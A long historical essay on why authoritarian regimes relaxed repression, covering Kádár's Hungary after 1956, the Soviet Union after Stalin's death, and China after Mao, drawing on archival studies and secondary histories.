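The case of Imre Nagy provides unusually good evidence of motive. Nagy, the communist prime minister who had sided with the uprising, refused to resign, which left Kádár's claim to office in doubt. When Nagy left the Yugoslav embassy, where he had taken refuge, Soviet agents seized him and took him to Romania.

*A Nagy Imre-per* (Rainer 2008) traces Imre Nagy's trial through Hungarian party minutes and Vladimir Malin's notes on Soviet leadership meetings. During 1957 the Hungarian and Soviet governments had planned a trial that would end in death sentences. On 5 February 1958, the day it opened, the Soviet leaders discussed it again, and Malin noted the need to show "firmness and magnanimity". They were hoping for a summit with the United States. Nine days later Kádár told his Central Committee that it could either postpone the trial or arrange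 a verdict that would not worsen the international situation. He called the second option very bad. When a member suggested passing the death sentence and then granting an immediate pardon, Kádár snapped that this would not work. The committee postponed the trial. It resumed on 9 June, after the West had responded coolly to the summit proposal, and the regime hanged Nagy a week later.

Rainer concludes that by 1958 Kádár bore the decisive responsibility for Nagy's execution, although he had apparently needed persuading early in 1957. Stibbe and McDermott (2015), in *De-Stalinising Eastern Europe*, stress that Khrushchev approved the execution even though Nagy no longer posed any ideological or political threat. Both accounts can be right. If Rainer reads Malin's very brief note correctly, Moscow would have accepted a milder sentence but did not insist on one.

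By the summer of 1958, Kádár was more secure than he felt. The regime had wiped out visible resistance, no faction threatened the party's unity, and Soviet troops were still in the country. According to Rainer, Nagy was hanged because Kádár apparently did not think either the regime or his own place in the party was solid enough while Nagy lived.

That would reconcile the delay with the instrumental view, but the hanging doesn't prove that Kádár was afraid. There is a little independent evidence that he was. In December 1957 he argued that an amnesty would extend to the chief culprits and weaken the system. His later conduct also fits, because in 1961 and 1962, when his position was stronger, he removed the hard-line Stalinists from the party without executing any of them.

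Revenge explains at least as much. Kádár relied on second- and third-rank Stalinists to rebuild the state, and the uprising had terrified and humiliated them. Recordings of Nagy's trial survive, and to Rainer the judge's shouting sounds like that of people who wanted blood. Kádár may have shared the feeling. In 1985 he told the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that courts had passed about 280 death sentences, and that he had asked his comrades to stop when the number matched that of the innocent people killed during the uprising. He also claimed that the party had never interfered with the courts, which its own minutes disprove, so his account is poor evidence of how the executions ended, though it does suggest that he thought of them as settling a score.

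The trials also spread fear. Almost every local community had one, and Rubicon describes their purpose as breaking up the networks of trust that had let villages and factories govern themselves for a few weeks in 1956. Yet the regime hid many of the results. Newspapers reported only about fifty death sentences, and in April 1957 Kádár said the new tribunals' verdicts should stay out of the press. Neighbours would have known who had disappeared, but a government interested only in deterrence would probably have publicised more of the sentences. Kiss (2016), in *1956*, discusses how the trials also served as propaganda that made Kádár's rule look legitimate by casting the uprising as a counter-revolution.

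Kádár could sustain this long campaign because Soviet protection kept him in power without domestic support. A ruler who depends on that support has a reason to limit executions, because they erode it. Machiavelli advised rulers to commit all their cruelties at once, but Kádár spread his over almost five years and still kept power for another twenty-seven.

### From the last executions to the amnesty

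The regime began with partial amnesties. One in 1959 freed people with short sentences. A larger one, which the International Commission of Jurists examined in *Analysis of the Partial Amnesty Degree of the Hungarian Government* (1960), followed on 31 March 1960. The novelist Tibor Déry, who had been sentenced to nine years for his role in the uprising, left prison in 1960. The decree behind the people's tribunals expired in April 1961.

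A few months after the last executions, Kádár adopted the slogan "whoever is not against us is with us," which his rule became known for. His Stalinist predecessor, Mátyás Rákosi, had demanded active loyalty, but Kádár offered to accept silence. Time's *Forget the Revolution* described the effects in 1962. Non-communist technicians held important posts in industry, attacks on the churches had slackened, and Budapest hotels sold Western newspapers in their lobbies.

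In November 1962 a party congress announced that 95 per cent of the people convicted over 1956 were already free. Many had presumably finished their sentences, since some were only months long. A general amnesty followed on 22 March 1963 and released 3,480 people. That figure probably includes some ordinary criminals, because The Press' *Release in Hungary* (1963) describes the releases as covering both political and criminal convicts. It also reports that István Bibó, the last member of Nagy's cabinet serving a life sentence, was believed to be free. According to Arcanum, the decree also pardoned officials who had abused their power in the Stalinist years.

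The amnesty left out repeat offenders and most of the armed fighters who had killed Soviet soldiers. Benjámin Hercegh, the first defendant in the Baross Square trial, stayed in prison until April 1975, and two of the men convicted with him died there.

Other concessions came gradually. Refugees who had fled in 1956 could apply to return. It became easier for ordinary Hungarians to visit the West, though they needed permission and could go only every few years. An economic reform in 1968 gave state companies more freedom from the central plan.

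### The bargain at the United Nations

After the invasion, the UN General Assembly would neither accept nor reject the credentials of Kádár's delegates. They could still speak and vote, as Time's *Humanizing Communism* points out, so the penalty was mostly humiliation. But the United States refused normal relations with Hungary as long as the "Hungarian question" stayed open, and Kádár's government wanted Western trade and technology.

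Borhi's *Dealing with Dictatorship* reconstructs the bargain that closed the Hungarian question at the UN. On 3 August 1961 an American official told the Hungarian mission in Washington that his government wanted all political prisoners freed, and hinted that it would then drop the question. The Hungarian government treated this as interference in its affairs, and carried out the three Baross Square executions 23 days later.

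The Americans tried again in the autumn of 1962 with a document that avoided the word "amnesty". It expressed the hope that Hungary, on its own initiative, would publicly release anyone still in prison over 1956. In return, the United States would get the UN to close its inquiry, pass no more critical resolutions and accept Hungary's credentials, and would open talks on normal relations. The Hungarian envoy showed the text to the Soviet ambassador, who raised no objection, but the Hungarian government hesitated until Khrushchev told Kádár that there was nothing wrong with accepting. The party congress made its announcement about the 95 per cent soon afterwards.

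The Americans kept their side of the bargain after the amnesty. *Hungary at U.N* (The Press, June 1963) reported that their delegate took note of the amnesty in the credentials committee and did not make his usual motion, and that the committee recommended accepting Hungary's delegation.

Borhi regards the amnesty as the first American diplomatic success behind the Iron Curtain, and cites the Hungarian foreign minister's admission that American pressure had ended the reprisals. The sequence of events supports him on the 1963 decree, but the larger change had come earlier. The executions had stopped more than a year before the final terms, and if the congress's figure was even roughly right, most prisoners had already left prison. Pressure had also failed when it was most intense, in 1958, when the General Assembly condemned Hungary's executions and the regime continued them. Romania had no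 such case before the UN, yet it also held three amnesties in the early 1960s, according to Stibbe and McDermott, although it too was courting the United States.

### Stalin's legacy, the farms and the economy

Both countries were responding in part to Moscow, where Khrushchev renewed his public attack on Stalin in October 1961, which other communist governments could not ignore. Takács (2013), in *Az állambiztonsági ügynökhálózat és az 1963-as amnesztia*, attributes the 1962 reorganisation of Hungary's security service to this campaign and thinks it also helped bring about the amnesty.

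The campaign gave Kádár Soviet cover to expel Rákosi and other Stalinists from the party in 1962. They were the people most likely to replace him if Moscow ever changed its mind, and he freed the remaining rebels only after he had defeated these rivals. This is the best Hungarian evidence for the instrumental view, because Kádár became more secure against the rivals he had most reason to fear just before the amnesty. But the evidence is weakened because the same Soviet campaign would have encouraged an amnesty whether or not he felt safer.

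The collectivization of farming is another possible explanation. In February 1959 the regime began forcing peasants into collective farms, which Rákosi had tried and failed to do, and by 1961 it had finished. Peasants had just watched the tribunals at work and knew how resistance could be punished, so lingering fear probably helped the campaign succeed. *The Hungarian National Museum History Exhibition Guide 4* (Baják and Ihász 2008) places the disappearance of open force at about the time the campaign ended. Once the land was in the collectives, the government had less need to frighten the peasants. The only evidence for this explanation is that collectivization, the special tribunals and the executions all ended in the same year. The sources record no discussion in which the leaders connected them.

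Kádár's own stated reason was economic. At a reception around the end of 1961, he approached an American diplomat, apparently for the first time in his life, and said he wanted Hungary to catch up with Austria. He complained that the Americans would overthrow his system in thirty minutes if they could, and admitted he would do the same to theirs, but he accepted that neither was about to happen. Such evidence of a dictator sounding secure is rare, though Kádár wanted something from the government he was talking to. The American mission had also concluded that the regime had grown more stable and self-confident and that resistance was weak and sporadic.

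Kádár had an economic reason to seek acceptance even though he didn't need it to stay in power. Prosperity required Western machinery, competent managers whatever their politics, and people willing to work. The strikes of 1956 had shown that co-optation was a better way to get these than terror.

### What the amnesty left in place

On 21 March 1963, the day before the amnesty decree appeared, the interior minister ordered the police to watch most of the prisoners it would free and told officials to refuse them passports for three years. An instruction of 1965 extended surveillance to everyone who had been sentenced to five years or more in connection with the 1956 revolution, including those whose sentences had ended.

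By Takács's count, which includes the keepers of flats used for secret meetings, the informer network had more than 45,000 members in mid-1953 and about 30,000 in mid-1956. It collapsed during the uprising, and the police rebuilt it to 15,647 by the end of 1959. It shrank to 8,824 by the end of 1963, mainly because the reorganised service dropped useless informers. From 1964 it grew again, reaching 12,715 in 1968. The police thought freed prisoners, returning exiles and foreign tourists all needed watching, so the relaxation itself helped to increase surveillance. Even so, the network stayed far smaller than under Rákosi, and fewer of its members had been blackmailed into joining. The share of agents recruited with compromising information fell from about a third in the early 1960s to barely a fifth by the middle of the decade.

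Former prisoners remained second-class citizens. Marosvásári (2006), in *Ahol a forradalom lángja föllobbant*, writes that in the southern city of Szeged a conviction over 1956 was a stain that people bore until the regime ended. They could lose their passports and any job that matched their education. Courts also continued to punish selected participants, sentencing István Papp in 1966 to ten years for his part in the uprising.

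Hungarians could not publicly dispute the official claim that 1956 had been a counter-revolution. Hungarian Review observes that official references to it became vaguer after 1958 and especially after 1962. The regime had stopped defending its account and preferred people to forget the events. In Davenport's terms, Kádár had tamed the state without pacifying it, because the killing had stopped but many restrictions remained.

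### How much Soviet protection explains

The Soviet guarantee was in force from November 1956 until the later 1980s, while repression rose steeply and then fell. Because the guarantee was constant, it can't explain the fall by itself, but it helps explain why the reprisals were so long and harsh. Borhi argues that Hungarian leaders took a rigid line with the Americans partly because they knew Moscow would back them whatever happened, and this would also have made them less worried about opinion at home. The guarantee made relaxation safer in the 1960s, since a few thousand freed rebels could not threaten a government backed by the Soviet army, but that was equally true in 1957, when Kádár was demanding more executions.

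Soviet troops protected communist rule in Hungary, but Moscow could still choose which communist ruled, and it had removed Rákosi in July 1956. Kádár's main worries in his early years were therefore his standing with Moscow and with his own party, which the troops could not secure. He relaxed repression after his standing with both had improved.

Because he depended on Moscow, Kádár also had to take Soviet interests into account. Soviet leaders pressed him to condemn the uprising while he was still wavering, then hinted at mercy for Nagy, and finally encouraged the amnesty because Hungary's isolation embarrassed them.

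Kádár never faced a second uprising like that of 1956, so his restraint was not tested as Franco's was after 1968. By the time serious opposition returned, in the late 1980s, Gorbachev was no longer willing to send troops to save communist governments. The party removed Kádár in May 1988, and his successors gave up power through negotiation, without a massacre. In September 1988, the state finally pardoned those it had imprisoned after the uprising. *Presidential Council Decree to Exonerate Those Who Were Imprisoned After the Revolution* (1988), in György Krassó's London opposition bulletin, dismissed the pardon as a symbolic gesture meant to quiet demands at home and impress people abroad.

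## The Soviet Union after Stalin, 1953–1964

Joseph Stalin spent his last eight years without a visible rival. He had won the war against Germany, he had long since killed most of the Communists who might have replaced him, and the police answered to him. His camps still grew, though a ruler who represses only as much as his safety requires should have let them shrink. *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years* (Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov, 1993) uses the camp administration's records to show that camps and labour colonies held 1.9 million people in 1938, during the mass arrests of the Great Terror, and 2.5 million in 1952. About as many again lived in exile in remote regions that they were forbidden to leave. Khlevnyuk, in *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953* (the initials are successive names of the police ministry), puts the combined total for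 1950, including prisons, at about 5.2 million.

Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and his successors began to relax repression within three weeks. They had no agreed leader and good reason to distrust one another. Repression therefore appears to have eased under rulers who were less secure than Stalin had been, which is the opposite of what the instrumental view predicts.

### Security without relaxation

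Executions had fallen a long way by Stalin's last years, which makes the period a less clear counterexample than the camp totals alone would imply. Of the 799,455 executions in police cases that Getty and colleagues document between 1921 and 1953, 681,692 took place in 1937 and 1938. The government abolished the death penalty in May 1947 but restored it early in 1950, and that autumn Stalin had several leading officials from the Leningrad party organisation shot.

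Most people in the camps had never opposed the government. In *An Introduction to the Economics of the Gulag*, Gregory attributes the camps' growth after the war to new criminal codes, returning prisoners of war and wartime collaborators. ("Gulag" is the Russian abbreviation for the main camp administration.) Thieves were by far the largest group. Ten years for stealing from a collective farm was a cruel sentence, but it was not a punishment for opposition, so the camp population overstates the extent of political repression. Political repression was also growing, however. In 1948 the police ministry opened special camps, with stricter discipline, for prisoners it classed as counter-revolutionaries.

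Some of the threats were real. After 1944 Soviet forces fought nationalist guerrillas in western Ukraine and the Baltic republics, and the police deported families to cut off the guerrillas' support, which accounts for some of the exiles. But Stalin also seems to have been preparing another purge in Moscow, where nobody was fighting him. In January 1953 Soviet newspapers announced the "doctors' plot", a supposed conspiracy by Kremlin doctors, most of them Jewish, to murder the country's leaders.

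A defender of the instrumental view can answer that Stalin was safe but did not feel safe. He was old, ill and suspicious, and Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the party, recalled hearing him say that he trusted no one, not even himself. Khrushchev had strong reasons to portray him as paranoid, though, and apart from such recollections, the main evidence for Stalin's fear is the arrests that the fear is supposed to explain. If Khrushchev's story is accurate, it makes the instrumental view consistent with those arrests but also weakens it, because it means that a ruler can hold nearly total power for decades and never feel secure enough to relax repression.

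### The amnesty of 27 March 1953

Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police from 1938 to 1945, took charge of a merged ministry of police and state security after Stalin's death. He quickly dropped the case against the doctors. On 17 March he proposed handing the ministry's factories and building sites to the economic ministries. Four days later he proposed abandoning construction projects estimated to cost 49 billion rubles, almost half of everything the ministry was building. On 26 March he sent his colleagues a draft amnesty, with a memorandum that put the number of inmates at 2,526,402. They approved it the next day. In early April he forbade the police to torture suspects.

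The decree freed prisoners serving five years or less. It also freed people convicted of economic and military offences whatever their sentence, along with pregnant women, mothers of young children, minors, older prisoners and the incurably ill. It halved the terms of many who stayed, but left out nearly everyone convicted of counter-revolutionary crimes. Bazhan's *The Rehabilitation of Stalin's Victims in Ukraine, 1953–1964* reports that some people at workplace meetings in the Kharkiv region said they were disappointed that the decree did not mention political prisoners.

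Historians disagree about how many people the decree released. Tikhonov, in *The End of the Gulag*, gives 1.5 million in three months, or about 60 per cent of all inmates, and von Geldern, in *Release of Prisoners from the GULAG*, gives a similar figure. Stibbe and McDermott report that the number of inmates fell by 1.2 million over the same three months, from about 2.5 million to 1.3 million. Bazhan writes that the decree was supposed to free 1.2 million, though Tikhonov puts the target nearer a million. New arrivals may explain part of the gap between 1.5 and 1.2 million, since the courts were still sentencing people, but they would have had to number some 300,000 in three months to explain all of it, which seems too many. About 1.2 million is the safer estimate for releases under the decree, and the higher figure may include people freed in other ways.

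The government tolerated some disorder and continued the releases. More than 330,000 people arrived in Ukraine from camps and prisons between 1953 and 1955, and the police there re-arrested 49,994 released prisoners, mostly for theft, black-market trading and other ordinary crimes. Factory managers refused to hire former prisoners until the Ukrainian government ordered them to. According to figures by the historian R. W. Davies, summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Gulag Accounts*, the whole forced-labour population, including exiles, fell from nearly 5.5 million in 1953 to 4 million in 1954 and under a million by 1959.

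### The slow release of political prisoners

The first amnesty changed nothing for most political prisoners. Gregory estimates in *“Arbeit Macht Frei” Soviet Style* that more than a million political prisoners, nationalists and hardened criminals remained in the camps. Many of them revolted, at Norilsk in the Arctic in 1953, in the Steplag camps of Kazakhstan in 1954, and in Kolyma, in the far north-east, in 1955.

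In May 1954 the government set up central and regional commissions to review counter-revolutionary cases. Von Geldern writes that the reviews freed several thousand political prisoners, which must be too low, since Bazhan counts about 15,000 releases through case reviews in Ukraine alone by early 1956. Reviewers fully rehabilitated only 1,801 of those people. The state released the others early but still considered them guilty. In September 1955 a separate amnesty covered Soviet citizens who had served the Germans during the war, so some former auxiliary policemen got home before Communists whom Stalin had imprisoned on invented charges. In Ukraine, local people beat some of the returning collaborators and set fire to their houses.

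In February 1956 Khrushchev, by then the party's first secretary, told a closed session of the Twentieth Party Congress that Stalin had had loyal Communists tortured and shot. According to the historian Stephen Cohen's essay in The Nation, *‘Zek’ Freedom Brings Back Memories of Stalin's Russia* ("zek" is slang for a camp prisoner), Khrushchev made sure that the 1,500 or so delegates could see nearly a hundred freed prisoners. Review commissions then went out to the camps. They may have released many people, but Elie (2007), in *Impossible rehabilitation*, finds that they rehabilitated very few. In May 1956 the KGB, the new state security committee, still counted 113,000 counter-revolutionaries in the camps. By 1960 the camps and colonies held 550,882 inmates of all kinds, about a fifth of the number in Beria's memorandum. Most of the nearly three million exiles regained their freedom of movement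 between 1954 and the early 1960s.

Soviet courts rehabilitated up to 800,000 citizens between 1954 and 1961, many of them already dead. *The Bolshevik Afterlife* (Casper, 2018) gives more than 900,000 for Khrushchev's whole time in office. Even the higher figure covers about a third of the people the state had punished on political grounds.

The difference between release and rehabilitation mattered a good deal in daily life. In Estonia, the authorities annulled fewer than a tenth of deportation orders (Niglas 2020, *The Great Review*). Estonians whose orders still stood needed a special permit to come home, and further permission to live in Tallinn or another large city. They could also lose jobs and promotions because of their record. Niglas thinks the authorities were cautious partly because anyone whose order was annulled could claim compensation for confiscated property.

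### A plan already in the files

Tikhonov argues that the releases started so soon after Stalin's death because a plan for them already existed. In his view, nobody could have planned the release of more than a million prisoners, from camps across the whole country, in three weeks. He believes he found the plan in the camp administration's archive.

In 1949 a deputy minister named Chernyshev proposed an experiment in the Pechora coalfield, in the far north. Inmates who had served five years would become exiles. They could build houses and send for their families, but would have to work in the coalfield for the rest of their sentences. Nothing came of it. In June 1951 another deputy minister, Mamulov, a member of Beria's inner circle, proposed a similar change for almost 70 per cent of the country's inmates. The ministry would keep only the most dangerous prisoners in camps, where it could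 guard them better, and the state would save 8 billion rubles a year. Dolgikh, the head of the camps, objected that the change would disrupt construction, free many repeat offenders and require a new penal code. The ministry's leadership rejected the plan. But the proposal included a list of 1.8 million prisoners, sorted by the law they were convicted under, and the ministry still had the list when Stalin died.

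The prisoners freed in 1953 closely resembled those on the list, as the largest categories show.

| Offence | Share of the 1951 exile list | Share of those freed in 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of public property | 35% | 33% |
| Theft of personal property | 24% | 24% |
| Official and economic crimes | 7% | 8% |
| Hooliganism | 5% | 7% |
| Profiteering | 4% | 5% |
| Theft under the law of August 1932 | 4% | 4% |
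| Total number of people | 1.8 million | 1.5 million |

The match is striking, but it proves less than Tikhonov suggests. Any two lists drawn from the same camps would contain thieves in roughly these proportions if both left out political prisoners and violent criminals, even if they were compiled independently. Beria's decree could also have followed the amnesty of 1945, with a higher limit on sentences. That amnesty, which celebrated the victory over Germany, released some 620,000 prisoners, mostly people serving three years or less. Still, Mamulov was close to Beria and his list was less than two years old, so someone probably looked at it.

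The evidence that the camps were a financial burden is better than the evidence that the ministry copied the list. Khlevnyuk found that the projects in the ministry's 1953 plan would cost an estimated 105 billion rubles in total, while 13 billion was allotted for that year. More than a quarter of prisoners on piecework were missing their targets. The ministry had started paying prisoners wages and shortening sentences for good work, because force alone got too little work out of them. It also needed almost one guard for every ten inmates. One unfinished Arctic railway had cost 3.3 billion rubles and killed many of the prisoners who built it.

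Yet the camps had been wasteful for years, and the officials who knew it could not get a large reform adopted while Stalin was alive. The cost of the camps explains why the ministry that ran them wanted fewer prisoners, and why thieves were released first. It does not explain the timing, which depended on Stalin's death, or why Beria let prisoners go home when Mamulov had wanted to keep them as exiled workers.

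The argument from cost is even weaker for political prisoners, and in 1956 the opponents of reform used it themselves. When the interior ministry proposed closing the camps and moving the remaining inmates to prisons, the KGB's chairman, Ivan Serov, replied that this would be more expensive. He pointed out that the prisons already held 152,000 people in buildings meant for 104,000 and had no workshops for useful labour. *Khrushchev's Gulag*, another study by Elie, concludes that some giant camps in remote regions survived until at least 1964, and that convict labour remained the only way to finance the penal system.

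### Pressure from inside the camps

The famous camp revolts came too late to have caused the first amnesty, but Khlevnyuk describes earlier unrest, rebellions and gang violence in the camps as the political side of the crisis Beria faced. The police had made the unrest worse by putting Ukrainian and Baltic nationalists, some of them experienced guerrillas, together in the special camps.

The revolts may have hastened the later releases. The government ordered the review of political cases in May 1954, the same month that prisoners at Kengir, part of Steplag, took over their camp. But the government was strong enough to crush the revolt, and in June it sent in tanks and killed dozens of prisoners, perhaps hundreds. It then went on reviewing cases so slowly that the special camps remained full of political prisoners for another year or more. Leaders frightened mainly by revolts would have emptied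 those camps first. Serov argued against reform by warning that special prisons for the worst criminals would drive them to rebel.

Outside the camps, the public exerted hardly any pressure. Casper rejects the idea that rehabilitation answered popular demand, because Soviet citizens in 1953 had no means of pressing their rulers for it. Many were still afraid. Stibbe and McDermott quote Anne Applebaum's history of the camps on former prisoners summoned to rehabilitation commissions, even after 1960. They often arrived in layers of clothes, carrying food parcels and accompanied by weeping relatives, certain that the police were about to send them away again. People this afraid of the government were unlikely to rise against it. Fear left over from Stalin's terror therefore made it safer for his successors to ease repression, as lingering fear may also have done for Franco.

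### Khrushchev and "socialist legality"

Khrushchev described his policy as a return to "socialist legality", which meant, among other things, that the police should stop torturing suspects. He seems to have been partly sincere, because he had approved arrests and executions himself, and every revelation about the 1930s endangered him as well as his rivals. He also went much further than his struggle for power required. In 1961, four years after he had defeated his main opponents, he had Stalin's body removed from the mausoleum on Red Square and proposed a national memorial to the victims. In 1962 he arranged for the publication of Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's short novel about the camps, *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich*.

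The Nation stresses the influence of a few old Communists who returned from the camps and exile in 1953 and 1954, especially Olga Shatunovskaya and Aleksei Snegov. They told Khrushchev and his ally Anastas Mikoyan what had happened there, and helped persuade Khrushchev to give his 1956 speech. Solzhenitsyn, who disliked Soviet leaders, thought Khrushchev had acted from a "movement of the heart". Much of the testimony comes from the returnees and the two leaders' sons, who naturally remembered these events as a matter of conscience, but the risks Khrushchev took are documented.

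The legality Khrushchev restored had strict limits. In 1956 he dwelt on crimes against party members and said little about the far larger number of peasants and other ordinary people whom the police had killed or deported. Niglas gives an example from Estonia. The Special Council, which had sentenced people to exile and the camps, was a police body. By law only a court could sentence anyone, so all of the council's decisions should have been void. Reviewers ignored this and checked whether each deported family had met the criteria for deportation, such as whether its farm had been large enough to make it a family of "kulaks", or rich peasants. In April 1957 Serov, whom Khrushchev had approved as head of the KGB, suggested that prosecutors should review only cases from 1937 and 1938. A belief in legality helps explain why Khrushchev went further than his colleagues wanted, but it had much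 less to do with why Beria began the process.

### Leaders who feared their own police

Under Stalin, high office was dangerous. Of the four men Gregory names as the notorious heads of the secret police up to 1953, only the first, Feliks Dzerzhinsky, escaped execution. Stalin's closest colleagues had risen to posts left vacant by people he had killed, and some had reason to think they would be next. When he died, they inherited a police force that could arrest anyone in the country, including them. Mass repression had protected Stalin against his colleagues, but now that the leaders were roughly equal, any one of them might gain control of it first and use it against the others.

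After Stalin died, Beria controlled the security police. Stalin's other successors arrested him in June 1953 and had him shot that December, after a closed trial on false charges of treason and espionage. This was one of Stalin's methods, and they used it to make sure that nobody could use such methods again. They also made the security police smaller and easier to control. The KGB dismissed 18,000 employees between March 1954 and June 1957, about 2,300 of them for breaking the law, abusing their positions or immoral conduct.

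According to Tikhonov, Beria was the last major political figure in Soviet history to be executed. After him, leaders who lost a power struggle in the Kremlin kept their lives. In 1957 Vyacheslav Molotov, Lazar Kaganovich and Georgy Malenkov tried to depose Khrushchev and nearly succeeded. At a closed meeting of the Central Committee in June, Khrushchev's supporters read out execution orders in the three men's own handwriting and accused Molotov and Kaganovich of personally approving, along with Stalin, 38,679 executions in 1937 and 1938. Under Stalin, the three would have been executed. Instead they lost their seats in the leadership and went to minor posts far from Moscow. When the Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964, he retired on a pension.

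Rivalry was a less admirable reason for the leaders to relax repression. Bazhan thinks that Beria hoped to strengthen his own position with his reforms. Casper shows that after Beria's fall, the other leaders began clearing the names of executed Communists to discredit him. Khrushchev later used the same executions against Molotov and Malenkov. In 1963 Leopold Labedz, one of the first Western scholars to study the rehabilitations, attributed them entirely to intrigue and self-preservation. Casper objects that all of Stalin's heirs were implicated to some degree, so reopening these cases seemed to run against their interests. This is a good objection for the leaders as a group, but a weaker one for an ambitious leader who believed that his rivals had more to hide.

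Nobody seems to have written down the leaders' bargain, so historians have to infer it from the leaders' conduct, which it fits well. Insecurity at the top explains most of the fall in political repression, including why it started when Stalin died, why the leaders turned on Beria and the police, and why they then spared one another. The cost of holding prisoners explains most of the releases of 1953. The great majority of those freed that year were thieves and other ordinary offenders, who posed no threat to the leaders and whom the ministry had wanted to be rid of for years.

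Security played a smaller part. The new leaders could release a million prisoners because they did not expect a popular uprising, but Stalin had been at least as secure and had kept them in the camps. Supporters of the instrumental view can fairly reply that leaders who restrain the police to save their own lives are still protecting themselves. But on that view, repression should fall when threats fall, and here it fell because the ruling group had come to see repression itself as a threat.

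### Where the relaxation stopped

The officials who wanted an end to terror also did not want trials for past terror. Fewer than thirty police executioners and interrogators received death sentences for Stalin-era crimes. Khrushchev's advisers who had returned from the camps urged him to punish many more, but he resisted, reportedly because he would have had to imprison more people than he had released. His renewed attack on Stalin in 1961 frightened thousands of officials implicated in Stalin's crimes. In 1962 Snegov and Shatunovskaya lost their posts, and rehabilitations nearly stopped. The Nation describes Khrushchev's anti-Stalinism as a central factor in his fall two years later, though the formal charges concerned his failed policies and erratic behaviour.

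Ordinary critics had much less protection than defeated politicians. The Hungarian uprising of 1956 alarmed the Soviet leaders, and that December they ordered party organisations to act against "anti-Soviet elements". Courts convicted nearly 2,000 people of anti-Soviet agitation in 1957, several times as many as the year before. Some had done little more than praise the Hungarians or curse the government while drunk. Penalties were still lighter than under Stalin. The Russian criminal code of 1960 set a maximum of seven years in prison for a first offence of this kind, whereas in 1937 the police could have shot people for the same words. In the 1970s the number of political prisoners rose again, and the KGB had some dissidents confined in psychiatric hospitals, but the mass arrests of Stalin's time did not return.

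Life in the camps also became harder again. *The Gulag after Stalin* (Hardy, 2016) describes how party officials, prosecutors, journalists and some camp administrators rallied in the late 1950s around the slogan "The camp is not a resort" and restored harsher conditions. Solzhenitsyn regarded the early 1960s as a continuation of Stalin's system or a return to it. According to *Former Soviet Union* (2013), a review of Hardy's research, later historians have qualified that judgement but not overturned it. Far fewer prisoners suffered under the new rules than in 1953, and most were common criminals.

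The worst violence of Khrushchev's later years was against workers. On 1 June 1962 the government raised meat and butter prices. Workers at a locomotive factory in Novocherkassk, in southern Russia, had just had their earnings fall, and they went on strike. The next day thousands of people marched to the party headquarters, and troops fired into the crowd, killing more than twenty. Courts later sentenced seven participants to death and about a hundred others to prison. The authorities secretly buried the dead in several cemeteries and kept the massacre out of the newspapers. The leaders no longer killed one another, but they were still willing to shoot workers who challenged them in public. They also became more careful about provoking such challenges, and kept the official price of meat almost unchanged until the last year of the Soviet Union.

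## China after Mao, 1976–1989

Mao Zedong died on 9 September 1976. Within a month his successor, Hua Guofeng, had arrested four leading radicals, including Mao's widow, whom the party called the Gang of Four. Their fall ended the Cultural Revolution, the campaign against supposed enemies of socialism that Mao had launched in 1966. Its toll is still uncertain. At the Gang's trial in 1980, prosecutors counted about 750,000 people persecuted and 34,375 dead, according to *The Four Modernizations, 1979-82*, a Library of Congress history published by Country Studies. The sociologist Andrew Walder used local histories from 2,213 counties and cities to estimate that 1.1 to 1.6 million people died from 1966 to 1971 alone and another 22 to 23 million were persecuted. His figures, quoted in *Justice Denied* (Chen 2026), are a better guide, because the indictment covered only what ten defendants could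 be blamed for.

Over the next few years the party cleared the names of millions of Mao's victims, handed collective fields to families to farm, and for a few months let people post criticism of it on a wall in Beijing. These changes had different causes and some lasted longer than others, though histories often describe them as a single thaw.

### Purged officials and "rightists"

Hua's government went on jailing and shooting its critics for two years. A 1977 directive ordered officials to suppress anyone who attacked Mao, Hua or the leadership under Hua, and courts handed down sentences in 33,000 counter-revolution cases in 1977 and 1978. Li Jiulian, a worker in Jiangxi province, was already serving fifteen years when a court sentenced her to death for "viciously attacking" Hua. A firing squad shot her at the end of 1977, and the next year the authorities executed Zhong Haiyuan, a teacher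 who had spoken up for her. The party cleared both women only when Hua fell from power. These cases fit the instrumental view because Hua was largely unknown when he took over and was punishing attacks on his newly acquired position.

The same government was already bringing back officials whom Mao had purged. It reinstated more than 4,600 of them between October 1976 and December 1978, according to the 8964 Museum, an online museum of the 1989 protests. Reinstatements sped up after Hu Yaobang took over the party's personnel department in December 1977.

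Hua announced the most important rehabilitations himself, at a conference of senior officials on 25 November 1978. *Hua Guofeng's Second Speech at the CCP Central Work Conference* (1978) posthumously cleared Peng Dehuai, whom Mao had dismissed as defence minister in 1959. It also cleared Bo Yibo and sixty others whom the party had branded traitors for renouncing communism to get out of a Nationalist prison, though party leaders had told them to do it. It readmitted Yang Shangkun, who had been accused of plotting and of secretly recording Mao. Hua declared that the April 1976 gathering on Tiananmen Square to mourn the premier, Zhou Enlai, had been a revolutionary movement. He promised that the party would no longer set up special groups to investigate its officials.

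The speech gives some idea of how safe the leaders felt. Hua said that conditions at home and abroad were very favourable and that the country's stability had been hard won. But he presented rehabilitation mainly as a way to keep that stability and unite the party for economic modernisation. He also worried that the factions of the Cultural Revolution would start fighting again, so provinces could correct local cases at rallies or in documents but not in newspapers or on the radio.

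By 1982 the party had reviewed and cleared 2.3 million cadres (party and state officials), according to a senior official's recollections cited by Chen. The total may include people the party only partly cleared. In Hebei province, for example, reviewers re-examined 41,000 cases from one earlier campaign and granted full rehabilitation in 31,000.

That campaign was the Socialist Education Movement of the early 1960s, in which outside work teams investigated village officials for corruption and other misconduct. They brought cases against more than 2 million of China's 11 million rural cadres. Yang's *Villagers, Cadres, and the Politics of Rehabilitation in Post-Mao China, 1979–1982* describes a man who lost his party membership in 1965, mainly because investigators could not believe he had bought a bicycle honestly. When the county cleared him in 1979, he set off firecrackers in his yard.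 By 1983 the party had revised more than 630,000 such penalties. Yang sees this as a way for the party to rebuild its ties with village officials. In the county Yang studied, nobody received compensation, and the reviewers did not question the work teams that had made the accusations.

In 1957 the party labelled about 550,000 people, more than a tenth of China's intellectuals, as "rightists" after inviting them to criticise it. Many lost their jobs or went to labour camps. In a 1978 report, Amnesty International welcomed news that the government would free thousands of them or restore their rights, but noted that political arrests were continuing. In June 1979 Hua told the national legislature that the party had finished removing rightist labels (Gardner, *1981*, 1982). Zhu Rongji, a young planning official when the party labelled him in April 1958, was among those who regained their standing,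 and he became premier in 1998 (South China Morning Post, *Four other prominent figures faced labels as rightists*).

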